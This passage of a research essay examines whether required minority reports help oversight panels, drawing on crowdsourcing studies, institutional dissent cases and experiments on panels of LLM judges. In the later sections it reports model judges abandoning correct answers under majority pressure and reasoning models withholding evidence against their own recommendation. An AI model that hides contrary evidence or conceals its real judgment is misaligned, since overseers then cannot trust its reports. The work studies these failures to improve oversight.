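Data labelling is a better test of whether arguments move people toward the right answer or away from it, because researchers can compare the labels with an answer key. They often pay several online workers to label the same item and take the majority's answer, but this method fails on hard items that confuse most of the workers.

Drapeau and colleagues (2016) built MicroTalk, a system that requires some workers to justify their answers and asks others to reconsider after reading an argument for the opposite answer. On a difficult language task, it improved individual workers' accuracy by 20%. The improvement was larger when the researchers counted only workers who gave complex explanations, so the quality of a justification may help in judging the verdict it supports.

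In MicroTalk, a worker reads a prewritten justification and can't reply. Chen and colleagues (2019) let workers who disagreed discuss the item live, in a system called Cicero. On a task similar to MicroTalk's, prewritten arguments raised the average worker's accuracy by 6.8 percentage points and live discussion raised it by 16.7. On another task, based on the word game Codenames, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

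Only 1.2% of the final answers in that last result were wrong, so bad arguments can have overturned no more than about 2% of the answers that started out right. This is rare evidence about f, the chance that a mistaken objection overturns a correct verdict, and it suggests that f can be very low when people can check an argument against clear rules. The first task doesn't support the same conclusion, because many more errors remained after discussion.

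The workers genuinely disagreed, and the system made both sides argue their case. Neither experiment therefore shows what happens when only the minority has to. These are also early results from two overlapping research teams, on short tasks with definite answers. A practical drawback of live discussion is that both workers have to be available at the same time. For the code change, the results favour letting one of the four evaluators who passed it answer the fifth's report and letting the fifth reply.

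Belton and colleagues asked 252 people to answer yes or no to ten forecasting questions and explain each answer. Each person then saw six to 18 other answers with written reasons, two thirds of which contradicted their own. The people with the most to read didn't report a significantly heavier workload than those with the least. In the largest groups, however, people found the task about seven points harder on a 100-point scale when the reasons were varied than when they repeated the same argument in different words.

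The test was fairly gentle, because even the varied sets contained only three different arguments for each side. It suggests that a handful of minority reports won't overwhelm a panel, but also that a panel doesn't gain much from numbers alone. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found that group size affected how likely people were to change their forecasts, but not how much their forecasts improved.

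### Asking before a verdict or after it

The timing of a request for reasons may matter more than its wording. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on people who expect to justify their judgments to others. Accountability makes people more careful and self-critical mainly when they learn about it before they form an opinion. It also helps if they don't know their audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgment.

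Accountability can do harm under other conditions. People who know what their audience believes tend to shift their views towards it. People who have already committed to a decision tend to spend their effort defending it, which makes them more confident but not more accurate.

Under the classical outlier rule, outliers must explain their estimates after they have seen the median. This encourages uncertain outliers to conform and committed ones to defend their estimates more firmly. Requesting a minority report after a panel votes would create the same two problems.

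Most of this research is about people who must justify a judgment to someone else, whether or not they disagree with anyone, so it doesn't test dissent directly. It does suggest a different order of events for the code-change panel. All five evaluators would know before they open the code that they must explain their verdicts to an engineer who will check their reasoning. Each would then submit a verdict, with a short note on what they examined and why they reached it, before seeing anyone else's. The participants in the study by Belton and colleagues also wrote their reasons before they learned that most people disagreed with them.

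The fifth evaluator has already written the basic case against the change by the time they learn that the other four passed it, so switching their verdict to "safe" saves much less work. The panel could still ask for a fuller report that responds to the other four notes. However, the evaluators would have to write five short notes on every case, including the many on which everyone agrees. LLM judges can do this quickly, but people who review hundreds of minor code changes a week would soon start writing the same sentence each time.

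## How have formal dissent procedures fared in institutions?

Governments, companies and regulators have run formal dissent procedures for decades. Unlike people who argue with strangers in an experiment, dissenters in an institution have to keep working for the same boss, who may have a strong stake in the decision. The dissent in the cases below is genuine, and most of the procedures give people a right to object. One, in China, comes close to a required minority report because it makes companies publish the objector's reasons. None of the cases has a proper control group, so they are better evidence of how dissent procedures fail or succeed than of how often they do.

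### A correct dissent that went unread

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. An agency that disagreed with part of such an estimate could add a footnote or a longer alternative view. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research wrote that the evidence wasn't compelling. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

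The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the estimate after the invasion. In its unanimous report of July 2004, it found that the intelligence had not supported the majority's nuclear judgment, and it agreed with the State Department's alternative view. The committee judged the estimate by what the evidence had justified in 2002, so the bureau's dissent wasn't merely lucky. Wyden (2004), a senator on the committee, criticised the agencies for publishing poor analysis when a better-supported interpretation was available.

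The bureau had met every requirement of a minority report by putting its objection in writing, giving reasons and including it in the same document as the majority's view. But in July 2003 White House officials said that neither President Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had read the whole estimate. The bureau's comment on African uranium was in an annex, and Bush had repeated the uranium claim in the State of the Union address that January.

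A more prominent dissent might not have changed the policy either. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that it is unclear how far the estimate influenced the administration. Congress, not the administration, had asked for the estimate, and Vice President Dick Cheney had said before it was finished that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons. A minority report can do little to change the mind of a reader who has already decided. Members of Congress were a more promising audience, since they voted on the use of force about ten days after the agencies finished the estimate.

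The public saw even less of the disagreement. The classified estimate said that Iraq was developing drones "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", and the US Air Force's intelligence director dissented in a footnote. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the Senate committee found that the unclassified version left out this dissent. It also dropped the words "although we have little specific information" from a passage on Iraq's chemical weapons. An AI panel could guard against such omissions by letting dissenters check how the summary for the decision-maker describes their objection.

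The estimate also shows that a minority report can't help when nobody disputes a mistaken claim. The State Department's analysts did not dissent from the claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which were wrong too, and readers had no correct minority view on either question.

Written dissents sometimes reach people who can act on them. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tyre factory, had waited too long to sue over unequal pay. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in her dissent that the majority had misread the law on time limits, and she called on Congress to correct it. Congress did so in January 2009. Ginsburg had addressed a body with the power to act, about a problem that a short law could solve. The correction still depended on political luck, because a similar bill had failed in the Senate in 2008,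 before an election changed the balance of power.

### Publicity at the Federal Reserve

Publishing dissents is an obvious remedy if they go unread because they stay inside an institution, but the experience of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is a reason for caution. Members may vote against the chair's proposal, and the committee publishes their votes. Until 1993, however, members had little reason to expect that outsiders would read a verbatim record of what they said in meetings. That year the committee decided to release transcripts after a delay of several years.

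In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) examined whether publishing transcripts of the US Federal Open Market Committee's meetings changed what members were willing to say. They modeled members with "career concerns", who care how outsiders judge them, and tested the model on the committee's deliberations. They found that publication had made members more reluctant to voice dissent.

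Votes alone were a poor measure of the change. Before 1993, some members argued against a proposal in the meeting and then voted for it. In a VoxEU column, Meade and Stasavage say they would expect publicity to discourage this kind of disagreement, and their results support this. Members had always left some disagreement out of their votes, and after 1993 they left more of it out of the discussion too. An oversight panel that measures dissent only by counting split votes would miss both effects.

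Their column also describes a change in how members talked. Earlier meetings were full of off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions, while later ones had more prepared statements, which may mean less real deliberation. Dissent can become a ritual when everyone gets a turn to speak but writes their remarks before hearing anyone else's and doesn't expect to change a colleague's mind. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee at the time, had told Congress that members tested new ideas in these meetings, rejected many of them, and changed their views as evidence emerged. People are less likely to try out an idea they may have to reject if they know strangers will read it later.

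Recorded disagreement may instead have fallen because members moved their arguments to informal conversations before the meeting. The committee could then still have benefited from the dissent, although the public would no longer have seen it. The study also follows only one committee before and after one change, and other aspects of monetary policy changed in the 1990s.

The evidence is a stronger argument against publishing a panel's discussions than against publishing minority reports. A transcript preserves the half-formed doubts that members need to voice while they are still thinking, whereas a minority report can leave them out. But a member who signs a report still has the same career concerns.

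### Company directors who have to explain themselves

China introduced a much more direct test of published dissent in 2004, when its stock market regulator ordered listed companies to disclose how their independent directors vote. These are outsiders who sit on the board to protect ordinary shareholders. They don't have to dissent, but if one of them abstains or votes against a proposal, the company must publish the director's name, the subject of the proposal and the director's opinion.

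Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), collected every such dissent from 2004 to 2012. They found 859 disputed proposals, and in 597 of them only one independent director dissented. Dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings. Companies had not published votes before 2004, so nobody can say whether the rule reduced dissent. They cite another study in which directors in Israel disagreed with the chief executive in about 2% of meetings, but the two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the effect of publicity.

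The dissents achieved little inside the boardroom, where 92% of the disputed proposals passed. This is unsurprising, because independent directors usually hold about a third of the seats and management controls the agenda. The other 8%, about 70 proposals, failed. Dissent may have caused some of those failures, but in 119 cases every independent director had dissented, so it's hard to know how often one person's objection made the difference.

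Outside the boardroom people took notice:

- Newspapers wrote three to eight times as much as usual about the company and the disputed subject, depending on whether one counts by month or by day.
- Share prices fell by about 2% to 2.6% relative to the market. The fall was 3% to 3.5% at companies with few institutional investors, whose shareholders had fewer other sources of information.
- New bank loans, which averaged 26.7% of a company's assets, fell by 4.9 percentage points in the following year compared with similar companies.
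- The regulator almost always opened an investigation. When three directors of a company called Ha Ci objected in June 2004 to deals with its controlling shareholders, the regulator investigated at once and penalised both the company and its chairman.

So a dissent that loses the vote can still change what happens, provided it reaches someone with the power and a reason to act. The objections also seem to have had some basis. They were more common at companies owed large debts by related firms, a frequent sign that insiders are draining money from a company. But investors and regulators may have reacted so strongly partly because dissents were so rare. If a panel of AI judges splits on two thirds of its cases, as Kohli's did, whoever receives the reports will soon stop treating each one as a warning.

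Boards reappointed 44.6% of directors who had dissented, compared with 55.6% of those who hadn't. Some dissenters may have wanted to leave a company they distrusted, but directors behaved as if they expected a penalty for dissent. Directors in China can serve only two terms, and those in their first term, who still needed management's goodwill, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders also dissented less, and lawyers dissented most.

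Ma and Khanna, in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found an even clearer sign that directors hold back. Directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left the board, or in the 60 days before that departure. Bad proposals are unlikely to have clustered in those periods, so directors probably had doubts all along and voiced them when dissent became less risky. A lone objection from an evaluator whose job depends on the developer may therefore deserve more weight than the same objection from an independent evaluator, and the dependent evaluator's silence deserves less.

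It is unclear whether dissent benefits directors in the long run. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained more board seats at other companies and were less likely to be punished when the regulator later sanctioned the firm. But *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese companies, found that vigilant directors tended to lose directorships, and suggests that companies may prefer lax ones. Jiang and colleagues also point out that China's corporate system is unusual. Either way, the most important result for oversight panels is that directors decide whether to dissent while the current chair still controls reappointment.

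### Replies and reprisals at a nuclear regulator

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may file a "differing professional opinion" against an established position, or a "non-concurrence" against a document still awaiting approval. Under the NRC's (2023) rules for differing opinions, filing is voluntary, but the agency must respond. A panel of people who know the subject reviews the objection, a senior manager issues a decision with reasons, and the dissenter can appeal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* adds that the panel has at least three members and that the dissenter can nominate one of them, which gives the objection a sympathetic reader without giving its supporters a majority.

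This process addresses the problem the State Department's analysts faced, because someone has to read the objection and reply. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing opinions since 2004 and surveyed the 12 filers who still worked at the agency. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. The survey is modest evidence of success, but it left out anyone who had quit, and a dissenter can add value to a decision without changing it.

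By contrast, 75% of non-concurrence filers who took part in an internal survey said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The difference may arise because a non-concurrence holds up a document that the objector's own managers are trying to get approved.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* called the procedure a valuable tool that generally worked as intended. It also found several cases in which an employee's rating fell in the period right after a non-concurrence, or formal objection, but couldn't show that the objection was the cause. People can easily blame a bad review on an unrelated objection.

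A later internal study, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that many people who had used either procedure believed they had suffered for it, reporting that they lost assignments or were passed over for promotion. The agency blacked out the percentages to protect the few people involved. Utility Dive reported that David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists had seen a full copy, in which everyone who answered the 2016 survey about differing opinions felt excluded from work and passed over. These respondents must have been few, because the agency received only eight differing opinions from 2014 to 2016, according to yearly counts in another NRC *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*.

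Beliefs about reprisals affect whether people dissent, even if some of those beliefs are mistaken. In a 2015 survey of all the agency's staff, about 62% said they would be willing to use the procedures and about 15% said they wouldn't. Of those who wouldn't, 82% gave fear of the consequences as the reason. About a third of all staff thought that objecting harmed a career, and half didn't know. But an institution can slowly improve its reputation for tolerating dissent. The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015.

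The duty to reply can also cause delay. The 2023 rules allow 135 business days for a decision, or just over six months, and another 77 for an appeal. That is an improvement, since a 2000 audit of the NRC found that some cases had gone on for years. At that pace, the procedure can become a formality, with the agency answering every objection too late to change anything. The 2023 rules added a faster track, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) still recommended quicker decisions and ways to settle disputes before they escalate.

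An AI company that updates its models every few weeks couldn't wait six months for an answer. But it could follow the same steps in the same order and limit each to a day or two: a reading by someone other than the dissenter's manager, a written decision and one chance to appeal.

### Nothing to dissent from at NASA

NASA comes closest to treating dissent as a duty. Its training slides, *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), say it is "everyone's responsibility to bring forward any substantive dissent". A person who disagrees with a decision that could have bad consequences can escalate the dispute to the next level of management. An older NASA guide, *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, also allows people to disagree but support the decision, and calls a formal dissent "a big deal". In practice, engineers must judge whether their doubt is serious enough to warrant a formal dissent.

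In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach. Four started working again, which allowed the capsule to dock. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts could safely return in it.

By August there were rumours of formal dissents over Starliner. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), NASA officials replied that there was nothing to dissent from because there was no consensus yet on what to do. Later that month NASA decided to bring the capsule home without its crew, and officials said the decision had been unanimous. Steve Stich, the programme's manager, conceded that the talks had been tense but denied that there had been a "yelling screaming kind of meeting".

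NASA's investigation, published in February 2026 and based on 66 interviews, gave a different picture. "There was yelling in meetings," one person recalled, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Another compared arguing for the opposing position to "pushing a rock uphill". *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigation's finding that people thought the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing every view, which led to "organizational silence". One interviewee remembered colleagues asking, "Why bother?"

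Engineers assessing whether Boeing's capsule could safely return its crew felt pressure for weeks before there was a decision they could formally dissent from. Some thought they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Technical teams lacked time to analyse the data. Meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case it decided the crew's return. A required minority report would have come too late to help with any of this, because it follows a vote. These problems have to be addressed earlier, for example by asking each engineer for a written view before the programme's leaders give theirs.

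Institutions also have to make clear who settles a dispute. One official told the investigators that there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams", the journalist Joey Roulette reported. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, thought that formally declaring a mishap after docking would have helped by making clear who had the authority to decide.

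Even so, the people who wanted more caution got their way. The investigation found that NASA's independent technical authorities and other offices felt ignored, and that senior officials had to intervene to get more data analysed before the final decision. Leaders then changed course, so dissent did alter a decision with lives at stake, but it needed that intervention to succeed, and officials described no formal dissent.

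The capsule landed safely without its crew, but a different thruster failed in the crew module during the descent. The investigators wrote that losing the one remaining backup "would have resulted in a loss of crew". Dissent about a risk can be justified even if the accident never happens, and an oversight panel that judges dissenters only by outcomes would discourage some of the best ones.

### The rules of AI oversight bodies

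*Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of US agencies by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, distinguishes two kinds of dissent procedure. Some agencies investigate a dispute and reach a conclusion, mostly when the dissent is technical. Others only give people a channel for their objections. Most bodies that oversee AI do not yet have even such a channel.

Meta's Oversight Board goes furthest in recording disagreement. It is a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, many of which are first made by automated systems. The Board tries to reach consensus but can decide by majority, and its published decisions describe the minority's view without naming who held it. In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspended accounts, a minority wanted users who seek reinstatement to recognise their wrongdoing and promise to follow the rules. Meta must carry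 out the Board's decision on a post and respond publicly to its recommendations, but it doesn't have to reply separately to the minority. Leaving out names removes much of the career risk that Chinese directors face, but it also prevents readers from learning whose dissents tend to be right.

The EU's regulation on its scientific panel doesn't require anyone to record or answer a minority view. The panel could add both duties in its own rules of procedure. For now, the closest thing to a minority report is the public hearing that any three members can request.

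Two other bodies summarise research for governments and do not rule on particular systems. The *International AI Safety Report* describes disagreements between researchers in its main text, and its writers have full discretion over what it says. It doesn't usually identify which contributors hold which view, and governments don't have to respond to either side. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the other body, a scientific panel of 40 experts, and asked it for a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. The resolution doesn't require a member who disagrees with the summary to write a separate opinion. Members of a body like this naturally feel pressure to agree on wording, and the Iraq estimate is a reason to put a serious disagreement in the summary itself, where busy readers will see it.

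Dissent inside AI companies is least protected where it might matter most. OpenAI's framework doesn't provide for separate views from members of its Safety Advisory Group, so nobody has to answer a member whose view was left out of the group's recommendation.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough after asking internal teams for feedback. Employees could also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promised to investigate these reports and protect the people who made them. That promise covered only breaches of the policy. An evaluator who thought that everyone had followed the policy but the model was still unsafe could say so as feedback, which the decision-makers could consider or set aside. By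 contrast, an NRC engineer with the same kind of doubt about a reactor could demand a review panel and a reasoned decision.

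## Do panels of AI judges keep a correct minority view?

A language model in the minority on a panel often switches to the majority's answer, and having the right answer doesn't reliably prevent this. The fears that keep people in institutions quiet shouldn't affect models, which have no boss or career. Panels that mix different models seem to keep correct minority views better than panels of copies of one model. In most of the experiments below, every member argues or states its view, and none requires only the minority to argue, so they test ordinary deliberation more than required minority reports.

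### One judge, with one advocate or two

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Supporters hope that a judge who couldn't find the answer alone can still recognise the better case, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims. In a consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it before deciding.

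Carro and colleagues tried both set-ups on 507 people, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing the consultant and both debaters. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. People who think that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement, so the researchers asked about this belief first and recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs.

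Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% moved from the wrong statement to the right one, and only 4% moved the other way. When the final question was about a related statement the debaters hadn't discussed, people were right 58.4% of the time, which is too close to guessing to show clearly that they had learned something general.

Consultancy made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. But people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, the largest increase among the single-judge set-ups. An engineer who reads a minority report with no reply from the majority could also become more certain without being better informed. The consultant argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned, so this is evidence about one-sided advocacy, not sincere dissent.

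### When the judge is a model

Debate helped models less than it helped people. Claude Sonnet 4 already chose the right statement about 85% of the time, probably because the facts were in its training data. Its accuracy fell to 79% after a debate, though that drop could be due to chance. It also fell from 84% to 77% after a consultancy, which was probably a real decline. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Three other commercial models showed no clear change, and none of the three small open models improved significantly.

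The small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Gemma 3 4B was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. On a panel of small models, the effect of a minority report could depend on whether the models read it before or after the majority's case.

Because the stronger models knew most of the answers, Carro and colleagues had few wrong judges to study. They therefore used a standing instruction to give each judge a general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't, and asked it to judge from that perspective. Before a debate, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a true belief chose the right statement about 91% of the time, and copies with a false belief did so about 13% of the time.

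The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the debate or consultancy. An asterisk marks an increase that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

| Set-up | People, before | People, after | Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs, before | Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3 | 48.8 | 51.5 | 48.0 |
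| Debate, one judge | 41.3 | 57.6* | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| Debate, then a majority vote of three | 43.1 | 62.5* | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| Debate, then a vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3* | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| Debate, then discussion | 52.0 | 62.2 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| Debate, then discussion until all three agree | not tested | not tested | 50.8 | 44.0 |

Voting produced the best results for people, but the researchers formed the groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate, without randomly assigning anyone to vote or talk. The people who talked got all of their improvement from reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose another five points. When one person discussed the debate with two models, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.1% over the whole process, which could be chance.

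No set-up produced a significant gain for the model panels. Forced consensus was significantly worse than the other three ways of combining judges, and weighted voting was significantly better than open discussion. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

### What happened to minority judges

In the three-judge panels, the researchers gave two judges one belief and the third the opposite belief. After the debate, each judge gave a first verdict, and the panel then deliberated. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, minority judges changed their answers 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

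Giving way to a majority can be reasonable, since the odd one out among reliable, independent judges is usually wrong. But minority judges were no more likely to switch when they were wrong than when they were right. In three-judge panels of one model, they abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In seven-judge panels, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. The three-judge gap isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that wrong answers are more persuasive, but these figures give no evidence that right answers are more persuasive either.

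Correct minority judges were also slightly more confident than mistaken ones, so low confidence doesn't explain why they gave up their view. Across the model panels, a judge's confidence depended more on whether its answer matched the planted belief than on whether it was right. For people, high confidence after a debate was a useful sign of accuracy.

The panels that had to agree also give a rough idea of how often a dissenter wins. In the earlier formula for the value of a minority report, s is the chance that a correct dissent overturns the majority, and f is the chance that a mistaken one does. Among the panels in which most judges had the false belief, 183 favoured the wrong answer after the debate. Nearly all of these probably had one judge with the right answer, but only five of the panels ended up choosing it, so s was about 3%.

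Among panels in which most judges had the true belief, 174 favoured the right answer after the debate, and 20 of these ended up wrong. But about 16 panels failed to agree, and Carro and colleagues counted those as wrong. Mistaken dissenters therefore won over between four and 20 of the 174 panels, so f is between 2% and 11%. At best, a correct dissent was about 1.2 times as likely to succeed as a mistaken one. That is below every break-even ratio in the earlier table, so if both kinds of error did equal harm, arguments in panels like these would not be worth having. Deadlock may also account for much of the apparent damage from forced consensus, and an oversight panel could send a deadlocked case to another reviewer.

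### Panels of different models

The pattern reversed when the judges were a random mix of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In panels of three, correct minority judges gave up their view 18.7% of the time, while mistaken ones switched to the correct view 25.8% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges, where discussion also raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In seven-judge panels made up of a single model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance.

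The experiment does not clearly show that a correct dissenter fares better among judges with different training. Kohli's finding that models from different developers share many errors is some reason to doubt it. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a made-up identity, such as a religion and a political affiliation, so the effect of the models can't be separated from the effect of the identities. And because the false beliefs took hold least well in the mixed panels, mistaken judges there may have changed their minds more easily because they were less committed to begin with.

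### What planted beliefs can't show

Dissent from judges with planted beliefs is only partly genuine, because the researchers chose those beliefs. The judges also have a standing instruction to keep to a perspective but revise it if the debate gives strong enough reasons. A mistaken judge that holds its position may be following the first part of that instruction rather than weighing the arguments, which makes the comparison between correct and mistaken minorities hard to interpret.

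The finding that minority judges switch more than majority judges is safer, because both groups included true and false beliefs.

Planting beliefs also made the minority right about half the time. On a real panel of five independent evaluators who are each right 80% of the time, a lone dissenter is right in only about 1.5% of cases, so giving way would nearly always improve the dissenter's answer. The results therefore apply more to panels whose majority is often wrong because of a shared blind spot than to panels that are usually right. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

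### How much silence a panel can afford

Some studies find that discussion makes groups of models more accurate, and others find that it doesn't. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, offer a mathematical explanation. Their model covers a choice between two answers, one of them right. Each member has a private answer and makes a public statement, and only the statements are visible to the others. In each round:

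1. A member sees what the others stated in the round before. If most of them agree with its private answer, it states that answer.
2. If most of them disagree, it withholds its answer with probability c and states the majority's answer instead.
3. A member that withholds comes to adopt the majority's answer privately with probability a. Mansuri and colleagues call this internalization.
4. A member that states its own answer may reconsider it. The more of the others disagree, the more likely this is.

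Suppose a member reconsiders with probability ρ when all the others disagree, and then settles on the right answer with probability r. Reconsidering moves members from wrong to right at the rate ρr and from right to wrong at the rate ρ(1 − r). The difference between these two rates is the net correction rate:

γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

Now suppose that nearly everyone is wrong and a few members have the right answer. In each round, this small minority loses a share ca of its members, who stay quiet and then adopt the majority's answer. It gains a share (1 − c)γ, because the members who speak up win over more people than they lose. The minority grows if the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when c is below a critical value:

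c* = γ/(γ + a)

For example, if members always reconsider when everyone disagrees with them (ρ = 1) and then choose the right answer 80% of the time (r = 0.8), γ is 0.6. If half of those who withhold also change their private answer, a is 0.5 and c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The right answer spreads at a withholding rate of 0.4, where the minority gains 0.36 and loses 0.20, but dies out at 0.7, where the minority gains 0.18 and loses 0.35.

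Whether a panel recovers depends on internalization as well as silence. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, c* falls to 0.4, and a panel with a withholding rate of 0.45 no longer recovers, even though its members speak up as often as before. If a is zero, c* is 1, so a panel whose members never come to believe what they merely say can recover at any withholding rate short of total silence.

Requiring minority reports is meant to lower c, and it could also raise γ if the reports contain good arguments. But if evaluators switch to the majority's verdict to avoid writing a report, the requirement raises c. It has no obvious effect on evaluators who have already changed their minds.

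The formula describes large groups in which each member sees at least three others, so it only approximates a panel of five. It also leaves out the content of arguments, so in the model a dissenter who names the faulty upload setting has the same effect as one who only says "unsafe".

### Tests of the withholding model

Mansuri and colleagues tested the idea on nine language models, mainly with a hidden-profile task about hiring. A panel of five copies of a model chose between two candidates. All five read a briefing that listed three good findings about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger. The members' private notes held more good findings about the stronger candidate, who came out ahead when all the findings were combined. In each of three rounds, every member gave a public recommendation and could share one of its notes. The researchers also asked each member separately for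 its private answer and told it that nobody else would see it.

The dissent here is closer to genuine than in the experiment with planted beliefs, because each member reached its answer from its own notes. But members could only name a candidate and reveal a fact, so they couldn't argue.

The researchers ran the task with three different instructions. In the first, they asked for honest answers and wrote, "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." In the second, they didn't mention agreement. In the third, they told members that the team valued cohesion and that contradicting the team had negative consequences. Withholding was lowest with the first instruction and highest with the third. The further a panel's withholding rate was above its own critical value, the less it gained from discussion compared with a vote on the members' first answers. The same pattern held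 on a second hidden-profile benchmark and on a set of medical diagnoses, but it was unclear whether it held on a set of questions that require several documents to answer.

Telling a panel of models to be honest is therefore an easy first step, but it wasn't enough for the reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They withheld less than the other models but stayed above their critical values with all three instructions.

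These comparisons don't show that withholding caused the poor results, so Mansuri and colleagues also controlled withholding directly in four of the models. Replacing every public answer with the majority's nearly removed the gain from discussion. Replacing every public answer with the member's private one, so that nobody could hide a disagreement, increased the gain for only one model, GPT-4o-mini. This second condition is the closest any of these experiments comes to compulsory dissent, although it reveals each member's verdict without requiring them to argue for it.

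The other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private, so they had no hidden dissent to reveal. The study counts a member as withholding dissent whenever it states the majority's answer after privately holding a different one in the previous round. This includes members who really did change their minds, perhaps because of new evidence, and they account for most of the "withheld" dissent in the reasoning models. The measured rate therefore overstates how often members still disagree but keep quiet.

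For many models, it is better to collect dissents before the discussion, because an evaluator that starts with the right answer may hold the wrong one by the end.

### Why better reasoning didn't help

Mansuri and colleagues also ran six of the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. This didn't consistently change how often members withheld dissent. But with this change, the panel corrected more errors and gained more from discussion in all six models. Members were generally less likely to adopt the majority's answer privately, so more of them still had the right answer in later rounds.

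Reasoning models also tended to share notes that supported their own recommendation and hold back notes that pointed to the right candidate. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, more often shared enough evidence to settle the question. It was worse at drawing the right conclusion from that evidence, but it still gained more from discussion overall than the reasoning models did.

A minority report from a reasoning model may have the same fault. The fifth evaluator could describe the missing permission check in detail but omit a line in the configuration file suggesting that nobody can switch the setting on. A panel can reduce this risk by asking each evaluator, including those in the majority, to list the evidence against its own verdict. It can also give every model the full file so that less evidence stays hidden.

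A panel may still need models that can reason. The task was to count findings about two job candidates, but a reasoning model may be the only member able to spot a subtle security hole.

### Debate against a plain vote

If discussion makes models conform, a vote on their independent answers could work better and take less computation. Mansuri and colleagues cite *Debate or Vote* (2025), by Choi, Zhu and Li, among studies that find debate between copies of a model doesn't by itself improve on a majority vote. Discussion mostly averages the members' first opinions unless something steers them towards the right answer.

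Debate can make AI judges less reliable. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often a judge's preference between two answers changes when the answers swap places. Panels of three different models that simply combined their judgments were slightly more consistent than their best member. Debates between copies of one model, playing a critic, a psychologist and a scientist, mostly made judgments less consistent. With a small Qwen model, inconsistent judgments rose from 13% to 33% of easy comparisons and from 39% to 65% of hard ones. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the order of speaking didn't make the small model's debates as consistent as a single judge.

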